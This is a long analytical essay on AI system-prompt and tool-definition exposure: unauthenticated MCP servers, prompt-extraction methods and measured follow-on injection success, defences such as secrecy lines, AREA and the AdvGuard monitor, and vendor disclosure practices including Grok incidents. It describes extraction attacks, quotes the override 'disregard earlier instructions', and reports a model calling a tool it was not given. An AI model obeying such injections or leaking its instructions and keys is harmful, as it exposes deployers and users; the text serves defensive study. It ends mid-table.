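If a public tool server has no login, a stranger may be able to use its tools directly, without having to trick a model. A single powerful tool can then be enough for a serious finding.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) found 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233 (41%) exposed their tools without any authentication. The researchers examined a random sample of these open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records, including phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers reported it to the affected party.

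*Exposed by Design* has a similar count from its third round of scanning, in which 106 of 464 servers (23%) exposed tools without requiring any credential. Its much higher figure for servers without OAuth also includes servers that require a key or token. Those made up 29% of the servers in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

*Exposed by Design* also counts 687 tools that seemed, from names and descriptions such as `run_command`, able to run commands on the server's own machine. Someone who could call such a tool without restriction might take over the machine, but the name alone doesn't prove that the tool allows this. The tools are probably concentrated on a few servers, since the largest round of scanning found only 41 servers with critical problems of this kind.

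Live testing produced stronger evidence. Nicolás Padilla, the study's sole author, manually verified 68 flaws on the 414 servers he tested. One tool for retrieving web addresses could also reach an internal service that may hold the server's cloud credentials. A reader of the definition could have suspected this, because the tool accepted any address. Another tool, for searching documents, was open to SQL injection, which an ordinary search description would not have revealed. No second researcher has repeated the manual checks, so the exact number of flaws is less certain than the finding that some could not be seen in the definitions.

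### Where the list and the product differ

A recovered list may overstate what a user can do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* describe controls that let administrators restrict an app by role, limit its actions and decide which ones need confirmation, so the same tool may require approval in one workspace but not another. A careful reviewer records the account type, plan, settings and date, and doesn't assume that every customer is exposed.

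The software can also fail to list a tool that exists. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) documents 19 reported problems in which servers did not make their tools available in usable form, sometimes because developers had registered them incorrectly. A missing tool might appear in the list after a routine fix, even though the company had added no new tool to its code.

The finding is more serious when the software runs a tool it never listed. In *The unauthorized tool call problem*, Czapla (2026) describes how Claude requested a function, `add_msg`, that he had not given it. The function existed elsewhere in the program, and the software ran it. In another test, he gave a model only a tool for listing reports on GitHub, but it also called one that returned his email address.

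This happened because the software looked up the requested name among all the functions it could reach and never compared it with the list sent to the model. Czapla got similar behaviour from Gemini and Grok. It seems to be uncommon, since models usually won't call tools that aren't on their list, and small changes in wording could make it disappear. But even a rare failure matters if a company relies on the list to keep private data away from an assistant that reads the web. The simple fix is for the software to check that each requested tool name is on the permitted list before running the request. Czapla says that the libraries he and his colleagues maintain now do this.

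Even a complete and correctly enforced list doesn't show what the code behind each tool does. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and used a language model to compare their descriptions with their code. About 11% of the tools had no description. Of the 17,030 that could be compared, 1,907 (11.2%) had descriptions that didn't match their code, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. The method seems fairly reliable, since 96% of the tools it flagged in a separate test on 400 real examples checked by people were inconsistent.

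The most common problem, found in 35% of the inconsistent tools, was a description that overstated what the code did. This can be a security problem. One tool for placing orders on a financial exchange was described as requiring the user to approve each order, but its code submitted orders immediately. A reviewer who trusted the description would have wrongly marked this action as needing approval.

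For about a quarter of the inconsistent tools, or 3% of those compared, the main problem was undisclosed side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. In another case, a tool described as a local PDF-to-text converter uploaded the files to an outside service. If the office assistant had this converter, a reviewer reading the converter's definition would see access to private files and no outbound channel. To find the upload, they would have to read the code or watch the network traffic while converting a test document.

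## Does knowing the hidden text help an attacker, and does hiding it protect anyone?

Knowing a product's instructions and tools probably makes some attacks easier, but nobody seems to have measured the advantage in a well-controlled experiment. Security specialists broadly agree that a company should not rely on keeping the text hidden. They disagree on whether a leak is itself harmful or only reveals existing faults.

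### The case that disclosure is not the real risk

In its 2025 entry on the subject, OWASP states that "disclosure of the system prompt itself does not present the real risk". It attributes the risk to two design mistakes: storing passwords or other secrets in the prompt, and leaving the model to decide who may do what. In one of its examples, a bank chatbot's prompt gives a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and OWASP warns that an attacker who learns the limit could get around it. But knowing the limit gains the attacker very little if the bank's payment software enforces it. If only the model enforces it, a customer who has never seen the prompt could exceed it by asking for a large transfer when the model makes a mistake.

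OWASP also doubts that secrecy can last, because users learn many of a product's rules from what it refuses and how it formats its answers.

Prompts occasionally contain secrets. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 assistants on each of six platforms where developers build and share them, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. They judged that 1,064 of the 1,200 leaked their prompts. About 1.6% of the leaked prompts, or roughly 17, contained access secrets. One of these assistants, a popular travel planner, had the key for a mapping service in its prompt, so anyone who read the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense.

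In a case like that, the leak itself does the damage, and the remedy is to remove the key. The other leaks were milder. All of them revealed how the assistant did its job, 5.1% gave workflow details such as tool names and parameters, and 4.7% included private reference documents. The total may be somewhat too high. When Yang and colleagues couldn't confirm a text with its developer, they accepted it if at least seven of ten attempts returned the same meaning and two researchers found it convincing. A model can repeat an invented text that consistently.

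### The case for treating it as reconnaissance

MITRE's *Tool Definitions*, an entry in its ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how knowing an agent's tools can help an attacker choose targets. The tools reveal whether the agent has access to a company's shared files and whether it can send email, so the attacker can pick the agents that offer the most value. This advantage doesn't depend on any secret in the prompt, and reviewers can easily overlook it when they examine one product at a time.

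OWASP has moved some way towards this view. In August 2026 OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list, in which "Hidden Context Exposure" replaced "System Prompt Leakage". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a security company, explains that the new entry also covers tool definitions and retrieved policy text. The entry treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, with severity ranging from informational to critical. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training page on the new category, gives an example near the lower end. The tool definitions an attacker extracts contain no password and break no policy, but they give the attacker names and parameters to target later.

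The practical advice has hardly changed. OWASP tells developers to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, adds that hidden context should never be the only control on who may do what.

Meiri (2026), who leads a research group at Akamai, states the reconnaissance view more strongly in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*. Meiri argues that attackers often begin with harmless-looking questions about an assistant's tools, roles and refusals, then use the answers to tailor a generic attack to that product. This is plausible, but Akamai's survey of public assistants can't confirm it, because the testers asked the questions but didn't attempt any attacks. The entry's scope grew in the new edition, but its rank fell from seventh to eighth, although Meiri describes it as more prominent.

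The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, are much less worried. In *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of their threat model, they rate the remaining risk from someone listing its tools as low because "tools are generally documented". That reasoning is sensible for a program whose code anyone can read, but it would be less convincing for a company's internal assistant, since an outsider may have no other way to learn that it can query the payroll.

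Known cases fit both views. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in the coding agent Windsurf, where an attacker could use the leaked prompt to abuse a poorly protected tool for reading web addresses and obtain sensitive configuration files. Like the port tools in Devin and Manus, this tool would have been just as unsafe if nobody had read its definition, but an attacker would probably have taken longer to find it.

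### What ExtraHerO measured

Li and colleagues tried to put a number on the help that a recovered prompt gives. Their paper presents ExtraHerO, an extraction method for long, structured prompts, and proposes a measure called adversarial utility:

adversarial utility = (attack success rate with the recovered prompt) − (attack success rate without it)

Researchers gave GPT-4o 150 different system prompts, from short character descriptions to commercial prompts of more than 4,000 tokens. They extracted each prompt with ExtraHerO and five other methods, then tried a follow-on injection, which succeeded if the chatbot printed a particular harmless sentence.

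The table also gives the share of structural keywords each method recovered. These words convey a prompt's main content, such as the assistant's identity, its specialist terms and its restrictions.

| Source of the recovered prompt | Structural keywords recovered | Follow-on injection succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.33% |
| output2prompt | 0.34% | 40.67% |
| PRSA | 4.79% | 52.67% |
| T-GPS | 10.38% | 70.67% |
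| Simple requests | 16.53% | 54.00% |
| RememberTheStart | 19.96% | 66.67% |
| ExtraHerO | 30.89% | 76.67% |

If each prompt counted once, the injection worked on 20 of the 150 chatbots without a recovered prompt and on 61 to 115 with one. The smallest gain in the table is 27 percentage points. (Li and colleagues give it as 6.67% in their text, which doesn't match.)

But the attacker's request also changed. The injection without a recovered prompt told the model to disregard its earlier instructions and print the sentence. The injection with a recovered prompt asked the model to print the same sentence to acknowledge the text that followed, which was the recovered prompt. Printing a few words to confirm receipt is a much more ordinary request, and many chatbots would probably agree to it whatever text came next.

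Other work confirms that phrasing matters a good deal. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) compared several wordings of a planted instruction, including the blunt kind, and found that presenting the instruction as an important message worked better than the other fixed wordings. So some, and conceivably most, of the gain that Li and colleagues credit to the recovered prompt may come from the gentler request.

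The result for output2prompt strengthens this suspicion. This method is meant to reconstruct a prompt from the assistant's descriptions of itself. Its texts contained only 0.34% of the real structural keywords, yet the success rate still tripled. Li and colleagues suggest that an injection needs only the critical constraints and can succeed despite errors elsewhere. But the keywords they looked for include restrictions, so the texts can't have contained many of those either. A simpler explanation is that any text resembling a system prompt would have helped, or that the new request would have worked without one.

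The experiment still gives some evidence that accuracy matters. All six kinds of recovered prompt came with the same request, so the request's wording can't explain why success ranged from 41% to 77%. The least accurate texts did worst and the most accurate did best. The results in between were mixed, with T-GPS beating RememberTheStart on about half the keywords. The texts also differed in length and style, either of which could affect the model.

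Li and colleagues also tested six agents that operate a phone, a web browser or a computer. Both injections told the agent to disregard earlier instructions, and the one based on the recovered prompt also specified an action. Using the recovered prompt generally helped, but the attack succeeded less often against the browser agent Browser Use. Even so, the researchers could use what they had learned about Browser Use's tools to send it to a page of their choosing. This is closer to what MITRE describes, because the attacker used knowledge of a particular tool. But nearly every browser agent can open a page, so an attacker might have done as well by guessing.

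### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would change only what the attacker knows. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* does this on a small scale, with the names of the user and the model. Correct names raised the attack's success by 4.1%, while wrong guesses lowered it slightly. A full tool list might be worth more than two names, but the same design would work. The researchers could keep the attacker's request identical and vary the text that goes with it:

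- no text
- unrelated text of the same length
- a prompt that a language model has written from the product's public description
- the recovered prompt
- the real prompt

The most useful comparison is between the guessed prompt and the recovered one, because an attacker can always guess. Suppose the injection succeeded 15% of the time with no text, 60% with the guess and 65% with the recovered prompt. Li and colleagues' measure would put the gain from the recovered prompt at 50 percentage points, because it compares that prompt with no text, but the gain over the guess would be only five. Testing the injection with the real prompt would show how much more a perfect extraction could add.

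The researchers should repeat the test with several phrasings and allow the same number of attempts in each condition, since an attacker with no inside knowledge would also revise a failed attack. They should count an attack as successful only if it causes a consequential action, such as the assistant in a test account emailing an invented customer record to an outside address. They would also need current models, because GPT-4o dates from 2024. They should test the tool list separately from the rest of the prompt, because nobody yet knows whether tool names or behaviour rules help an attacker more.

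### Kerckhoffs's principle

The idea that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows its design is much older than computers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system must not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key had to be secret, and it was short and easy to change. Engineers now apply this principle to security in general.

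Kerckhoffs's principle allows a design to be kept secret, as long as the system would still be secure if the design became known. Similarly, a bank may keep its building plans private, as long as the vault would hold against a thief who had a copy.

An AI product's system prompt and tool list are part of its design, and keeping them secret is a poor way to protect the product. The software gives them to the model with every user message, and the model can repeat them. The passwords and access tokens that the surrounding software holds are better secrets to rely on, because a company can replace a stolen token in minutes, and the attacker's copy stops working. If an attacker learns that an assistant can delete files, the company can't make that knowledge useless without changing the product.

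A cipher with a good key resists practically every attempt, whereas a model refuses only some of the time. This leaves a little room for secrecy. Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the 13.33% success rate that Li and colleagues measured without a recovered prompt, ten attempts would give a 76% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt with the best recovered prompt. So even if the whole difference in their experiment came from knowing the prompt, the attacker would need only about nine more tries if it were hidden.

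Real attempts aren't independent, and if one fails, every similar one may fail too. Nine extra tries could also be enough for the company to notice. Secrecy therefore helps most when an attacker gets few attempts. Someone emailing a stranger's private assistant may get one chance and never learn what happened, so I expect a hidden tool list to give an internal assistant some extra protection. I expect it to give a public chatbot almost none, because an attacker can open an account and practise until something works.

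### How well attempts to hide the text work

The easiest protection to add is a line in the prompt telling the model to keep its instructions secret. In Yang and colleagues' survey of 1,200 assistants, about 52% of the leaked prompts contained one. That doesn't prove such lines are useless, because the assistants that didn't leak may have had them more often. But about 553 assistants leaked despite the instruction, and only 136 didn't leak at all. Even if all 136 had the instruction, about 80% of the assistants that had it still leaked.

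Li and colleagues found a larger effect on GPT-4o. With a secrecy instruction in place, the share of structural keywords that ExtraHerO recovered fell from 49.9% to 14.6%. The results for output2prompt and PRSA rose slightly, from very low levels. Both work from an assistant's descriptions of itself, so a ban on revealing the prompt may not affect them much. The researchers didn't repeat the follow-on injection with the instruction in place, so it is unclear whether recovering less text would have made that attack harder. *Just Ask* calls the 18.4% reduction from its own longer instruction the practical upper bound for this kind of defence, but it tested only two instructions, and another might work better.

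Yang and colleagues offer an explanation for these failures. As a model writes each token, it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, which affects how much that token contributes to the next one. They compared the average attention on the secrecy instruction (A_def) with the average attention on the attacker's request (A_adv):

defence attention ratio = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

The ratio tended to be lower in successful extractions, starting with the first token of the reply. The attacker's request starts with only a small lead in the raw scores. The model then converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score, so a one-point lead produces nearly three times the weight.

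The researchers' own defence, AREA, adds a trained sequence of numbers after the secrecy instruction to draw the model's attention back to it. Models using AREA leaked about as little as those using the strongest rival defences and scored over 33% higher on usability. This fits the explanation that leaks happen when attention drifts from the instruction, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers also trained AREA to refuse extraction requests.

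They compared the existing defences on three small open models, using 50 system prompts. A language model scored each defence from 1 to 10 on how much of the prompt leaked and on how useful the answers to ordinary questions were.

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of added wording, including a decoy prompt | 5.25–7.09 | 6.00–7.63 |
| PromptKeeper, which checks the output | 2.53–5.85 | 3.99–5.57 |
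| PromptObfuscation, which replaces the prompt with trained numbers | 1.12–1.14 | 4.34–5.34 |
| SysVec, which moves the instructions inside the model | 1.08–1.95 | 3.98–4.36 |

The defences that leaked least also made the assistants noticeably less useful, so a company that wants its chatbot to answer customers properly might reasonably prefer to risk a leak.

The simplest output filter, which *PSM* used as a comparison, blocks any reply containing five consecutive words from the prompt. It misses paraphrases and translations, and it could block a harmless reply that quotes the refund policy. The more sophisticated PromptKeeper tests how probable the reply is given the hidden prompt, but it relies on ordinary replies being fairly alike. Open-ended questions produce varied replies, so they trigger too many false alarms.

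Replacing the prompt with a proxy protects it better in these tests. A proxy produces the same behaviour but reveals little if the model repeats it. ProxyPrompt, for example, searches for a set of numbers to replace the text. According to *Just Ask*, this requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't have the weights, so the provider would have to build in the protection.

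Another approach is to look for suspicious sequences of questions. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a monitor that checks each question before it reaches the model. It blocks obvious extraction attempts immediately. It links each remaining question to the most similar earlier one, then uses a trained classifier to judge whether the resulting pattern looks like extraction or ordinary follow-up questions.

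AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks in mixed traffic and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless activity. When the researchers tested it against two automated attacks that adapt to the replies, exact copies of the prompt leaked in no more than 1% of cases. These are strong results, but at a 3.4% error rate, a service that gets a million harmless questions a day could block 34,000 of them. Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who spread their questions over several accounts, and they note that a drop in measured leakage doesn't prove confidentiality.

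None of these defences helps when the prompt is in a program on the user's own computer, as it is with Claude Code.

### Controls that work when the prompt is public

In announcing its new list, OWASP (2026) quotes its founder Steve Wilson's advice to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable controls around what it can access and do. For example, suppose that a bank's assistant can read a customer's messages, look up balances and transfer money, and that an attacker has a perfect copy of its system prompt and tool list.

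The copy should contain no passwords or keys. The model only has to request a transfer, and the bank's software can add the password for the payment system when it carries out the request. The same change would have protected the travel planner's mapping key. Rules that lose their value once people know them, such as the signs of fraud a bank looks for, also belong in software that the model can't read.

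Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access that its job requires. The balance tool would be much safer if the software took the account from the customer's login than if the model supplied an account number and the prompt told it to use only the customer's own. The safer tool has no account number parameter, so an attacker who reads its definition finds no account number to change. OWASP also recommends separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, so the agent that reads messages from strangers need not be able to transfer money.

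Authorisation, the decision about who may do what, belongs in the payment software, which can reject any transfer that would take the day's total above $5,000. The prompt can still include the limit so that the assistant can explain it to customers.

SecureFlag goes further and advises developers to keep role hints and authorisation requirements out of tool descriptions. This gives an attacker less to read, but a model that isn't given the rules will request things that the software refuses. If the software enforces the rules reliably, a clear description is probably worth the small disclosure.

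A transfer of $4,900 to a fraudster would pass all of these checks, because the customer is allowed to make it. The bank needs the customer to approve the transfer on a screen that the model doesn't control, with the payee and amount taken from the actual payment request. If the assistant wrote the summary itself, an injected instruction could make it describe the payment as a gas bill. The bank should ask for approval only for actions that matter, so that customers keep reading what they approve.

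The attacker might want the customer's data instead of money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's advice to restrict what a model can reach on the network, which makes it harder to send data out. The bank could let its assistant open only the bank's own help pages, and block images from other sites in the chat window. A transfer can also send data out if the model can write private details in the payment reference. The bank could limit references to a short list of choices, or allow free text only for payees the customer has already approved.

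The evidence for which of these problems to tackle first is better than the evidence for how much each control helps. OWASP checked its members' votes against 7,714 recorded incidents, giving the incidents a quarter of the weight. Invicti reports that excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs) rose from sixth place to third, and that the votes and incidents closely agreed. But we can't tell from a list of incidents how many attacks a given control would have stopped.

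To find out whether knowing the hidden text would help someone attack its product, a company can give its testers the full system prompt and tool list at the start. If testers of a bank's assistant can move money or extract a customer's record in a test account, the bank has a fault to fix, whether or not anyone outside has read the prompt.

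## Who should publish hidden instructions, and in what form?

A company that tests its own product can give the testers the hidden text, but customers and independent reviewers have to rely on what the vendor publishes or what somebody extracts. Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google all publish some of this text, though each leaves out something different. Outsiders find much of the missing text, but they disagree about how much of it to put online.

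### What the main vendors publish

| Vendor | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dated core prompts for the Claude chat apps, back to July 2024 | Tool descriptions, the versions used with web search, and the prompts of Claude Code and Cowork |
| xAI | Grok's prompts, on GitHub since May 2025 | At least one text that Grok was using in July 2025 |
| OpenAI | The code of Codex CLI, including its prompts | ChatGPT's prompts |
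| Google | The code of Gemini CLI, including its prompt and tools | The prompts of its Gemini chat app |

Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, announced on 26 August 2024 that the company would publish Claude's system prompts. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reports that experts mostly welcomed the decision and describes it as a way to gain an edge over OpenAI.

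Each Claude model now has a page with dated entries. The page for Haiku 4.5, for example, shows that Anthropic revised the prompt in January 2026, three months after the first version. Willison ran a script over the whole archive and found that Fable 5.1's prompt was the first to include web addresses outside Anthropic's sites. The addresses belong to three services that offer safety information about drugs. It would be hard to show from leaked copies that this prompt was the first, because an earlier copy might be incomplete.

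OpenAI and Google publish the prompts of their coding agents but withhold those of their chat products, the reverse of what Anthropic does. When Google released Gemini CLI in June 2025, Willison found its main prompt in one source file and counted eleven tools in the code, including ones for running commands, writing files, retrieving web pages and remembering facts about the user. A security reviewer can learn more from this code than from Anthropic's archive, which leaves out the tools.

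OpenAI has sometimes let people extract a chat prompt that it hasn't published. In July 2025 it added a study mode to ChatGPT and said the feature ran on instructions it had written with teachers. Willison got the same text from ChatGPT several times and concluded that OpenAI had mostly stopped trying to prevent extraction. But a few weeks later he found GPT-5 very resistant to revealing the text that OpenAI adds to developers' requests. A vendor that tolerates extraction hasn't promised that the extracted text is accurate or that it will announce changes to the prompt.

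In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. He left out xAI, possibly because of its record.

### How xAI came to publish Grok's prompts

At first xAI neither published nor protected Grok's prompts. In February 2025 several users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction and blamed an employee who had added it without asking anyone. Babuschkin said that xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out. He also wrote, in a post he later deleted, that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

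This is probably the clearest case of a vendor acting because someone recovered its prompt. An instruction to leave out certain sources is hard to detect from the answers alone, because a user sees only the sources that remain.

The next incident, on 14 May 2025, was much more visible. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within hours, and somebody deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then announced that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

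VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's promise to start publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. Because the unauthorized edit to Grok had bypassed the company's review process, xAI also promised stricter checks on employees and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

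The new policy left some questions unanswered. Grok also cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not made clear whether the same edit caused this.

In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison searched the prompts that xAI had published and identified two instructions as likely causes. They told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. Two days later he reported that xAI had blamed different wording, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That line did not appear in the history of the published prompts.

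Willison reasoned sensibly, but the official prompt he relied on was incomplete. Readers tend to trust an official prompt more than a leaked one, so a gap in it can mislead them more. Willison attributed the gap to xAI updating the repository by hand and suggested that the company publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

Another developer, Ian Bicking, doubted that a prompt alone could be the cause, since a small change to the instructions would not push other companies' models into racism. If he is right, even a complete set of prompts would have left out something important about how xAI trained Grok.

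The repository did help with a smaller fault that month. When asked for its surname, Grok 4, which had none, searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI's correction, posted on GitHub, was an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. Willison could later see that xAI had added "even when asked" to the instruction.

### What a government buyer can ask for

A vendor can also show a prompt to a customer without publishing it. U.S. federal agencies have had rules on this since 2025, though the rules are weaker than some descriptions suggest.

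*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, but may instead disclose specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents.

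The White House budget office turned the order into guidance that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets two levels of disclosure. At the minimum level, agencies must request four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, system or data
- resources such as user guides
- a way for users to report bad answers

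System prompts belong to the second level, which an agency may choose if it needs more information. OMB is mainly interested in instructions about what the model should do when reliable information is missing or contradictory. An agency may also ask a company that resells another developer's model to disclose any system prompt it has added. The guidance does not require vendors to publish their system prompts, and it tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

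The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has since written a standard contract clause. The June 2026 draft listed system prompts among the ways a contractor might introduce bias, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. The draft also let the government test a model without warning, using its own questions. Such tests usefully supplement reading the prompt because they can also reveal bias from training. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the policy around 1 October, ahead of formal rulemaking. According to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, it was due to take effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested.

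### Documentation or trade secret?

Willison (2025) argues that a company that hides its system prompt and tool descriptions deprives its most sophisticated users of the most useful documentation of its service.

One of his examples is a feature that Anthropic introduced in June 2025, which let people build small web apps that send their own requests to Claude. He found the important details in a leaked tool description. According to the description, Claude would not see errors once an app was running and should test the requests beforehand. This would have helped anyone whose app kept failing. But Anthropic changed how the feature worked by the end of July, so people relying on the leaked description would soon have had the wrong instructions, and an official, dated copy would have served them better.

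Vendors have said much less in public about why they keep such text secret, but the government's consultation gives indirect evidence of their reasons. GSA's first draft, from March 2026, did not protect trade secrets. Under the June version, contractors need not disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes this change as an apparent response to industry's concerns. A vendor might argue that its system prompt is a trade secret.

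The fear of helping competitors is a poor reason to withhold Claude Code's prompts, because any competitor can already read them in Piebald's archive. Withholding them keeps them from customers who don't know the archive exists. The fear is reasonable when the text stays on a vendor's servers and few people have extracted it.

A better reason for a vendor to hesitate may be that readers will rely on whatever it publishes. If the company forgets an update, as xAI seems to have done, the official copy will mislead them. But this is mainly a reason to publish automatically rather than to withhold the instructions.

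The most useful form would combine dated versions, as in Anthropic's archive, with tool definitions, as in the Gemini CLI code. Each text would state which product and settings it applies to. The vendor could still leave out a few lines that lose their value once people know them, provided it marked the gaps.

### Should outsiders publish what they recover?

Publishing a recovered prompt can help users judge their own risk. A company deciding whether to let Devin work on its private code would want to know that the agent could open its own machine to the internet. Cognition had written this in the tool definition, but Rehberger brought it to customers' attention.

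Publishing hidden instructions also lets other people check a finding. When Liu posted Bing's rules in 2023, von Hagen could compare them with his own copy. If a researcher reports only that a product has "dangerous tools", readers can't check the claim.

The third benefit is that publication puts pressure on the vendor, as it did with Grok in February 2025. This pressure works best when the text itself is embarrassing. Publicity about a technical flaw may have less effect, since Rehberger published the flaws he found in Manus without knowing whether the company would fix them.

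However, publishing hidden instructions may help attackers before the vendor has fixed the problem. The risk is greater for a company's internal assistant than for a public chatbot, whose prompt an attacker can usually extract anyway.

Competitors could also benefit from borrowing a recovered prompt's wording, though they might gain little from a prompt full of corrections for another company's model.

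Errors may be a more common harm than either of these. The doubtful report that Grok 4 Heavy hid its prompt reached Willison through Jeremy Howard, a well-known AI researcher. The product cost $300 a month, so few readers could have checked the claim. Anyone who read Willison's post early, or saw only Howard's message, could easily have missed the corrections Willison added later.

Collectors can also introduce errors by tidying a text. *Claude's system prompt* (2025), a post on Breunig's blog, includes a note from Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who runs the collection system_prompts_leaks. Johnson had posted several versions of a Claude prompt to make it readable, and he called deciding how to share it "quite a headache". He then recommended the file closest to Claude's original output and explained at the top of it how to reproduce the result. This is good for readers, who can see where the text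 came from, but it also distributes an extraction method along with the prompt.

The last risk is exposing private information. A captured request contains whatever the product sent, which may include the user's saved preferences, notes from earlier chats or passages from an employer's files. In June 2025 Willison tried a tool that records everything Claude Code exchanges with Anthropic, and he posted an example. Along with the tool definitions, the record showed what Claude had learned from the project's code, including the name of the file where his software stores its access keys. He lost nothing by posting it, because the project was his own open-source work and the record didn't include the keys. A similar record from a private project could reveal a customer's code.

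### Three practices compared

Rehberger publishes individual flaws in named products. He published Manus's full system prompt alongside his account of the product's flaws. He had told the vendor about the flaws in June 2025, and he sent it a draft of the post for comment before publishing it on his blog, Embrace The Red, in August. In the post, he blanked out parts of the planted text that made the attack work.

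The post gives users a specific warning and suggests several fixes. It withholds parts of the attack text, which stops someone from simply copying it, but a capable attacker could probably fill in the blanks because the post explains the purpose of each step. If Manus had not fixed the flaws before the post was published, publication put users at real risk. Without the post, however, users would have kept connecting private data to a product with known weaknesses.

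It is harder to say why the finding required the whole prompt, because a reader could have understood the problem from the definition of the port tool alone. Posting the rest lets both other researchers and attackers look for flaws that Rehberger missed.

Patsakis and colleagues took the most cautious approach. They used only text already public, extracted nothing themselves and published no private user data. They reported totals for each vendor and avoided highlighting individual instructions that might help someone evade a product's rules. They also named the exact version of each collection they used, so other researchers can download the same files and repeat the counts.

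The paper's approach adds very little risk, but it relied on volunteers who did the extraction and accepted any risks involved. It also can't warn the users of one product about a dangerous tool. Even vendor-level results can help an attacker a little. The paper names the vendors whose prompts combine two or more defensive techniques, so an attacker could look for a target among the others, though those vendors may have defences outside the prompt.

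*Just Ask* was the most open of the three. The researchers extracted new text from named models and products, then released their code, their data and some of the extracted files. They say in their ethics statement that they used ordinary access, respected rate limits and did not bypass any login. *Just Ask* argues that defenders can't protect themselves against methods they don't know about, and that any user could already do what the researchers did.

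These two arguments conflict. If the methods were already available to everyone, releasing them teaches defenders little. The researchers' better argument is that they made extraction systematic and efficient, which lets a company test its own assistant before someone else does. But attackers benefit from that efficiency too. The added risk is concentrated in the eight models whose hidden instructions could not be extracted with a single request.

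In the ethics statement, the researchers also say they follow the principles of coordinated disclosure because their findings concern a general weakness and don't target particular deployments. This uses the term loosely, since coordinated disclosure normally means telling the vendor and allowing time for a fix, and the statement mentions neither. The paper also gives results for five named products, including Cursor and Perplexity, and notes that an attacker could use the rules in the recovered text to plan a way around them.

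Another concern is that someone who finds one of the released files without reading the paper might mistake it for a product's real prompt. The release is described as containing "extracted ground-truth files", but most of the texts recovered in the study were weak paraphrases. The files are unlikely to expose private data, though, because most of the models were reached through a developer interface with no personal account history.

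Rehberger's practice seems the best of the three for a flaw that an attacker could use today, because it gives users a specific warning and gives the vendor some time to fix it. The practice of Patsakis and colleagues gives readers nearly everything they need from a study of how companies write prompts. The *Just Ask* release would be easier to defend if the researchers had first notified the vendors of the five products and labelled each text with its estimated accuracy.

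### Prompts, tool names, flaws and methods

People arguing about "publishing the prompt" often confuse disclosures with quite different risks. The office assistant described earlier, which could read email, search company files and retrieve any web page, illustrates these differences.

| What someone publishes | Example | What an attacker gains |
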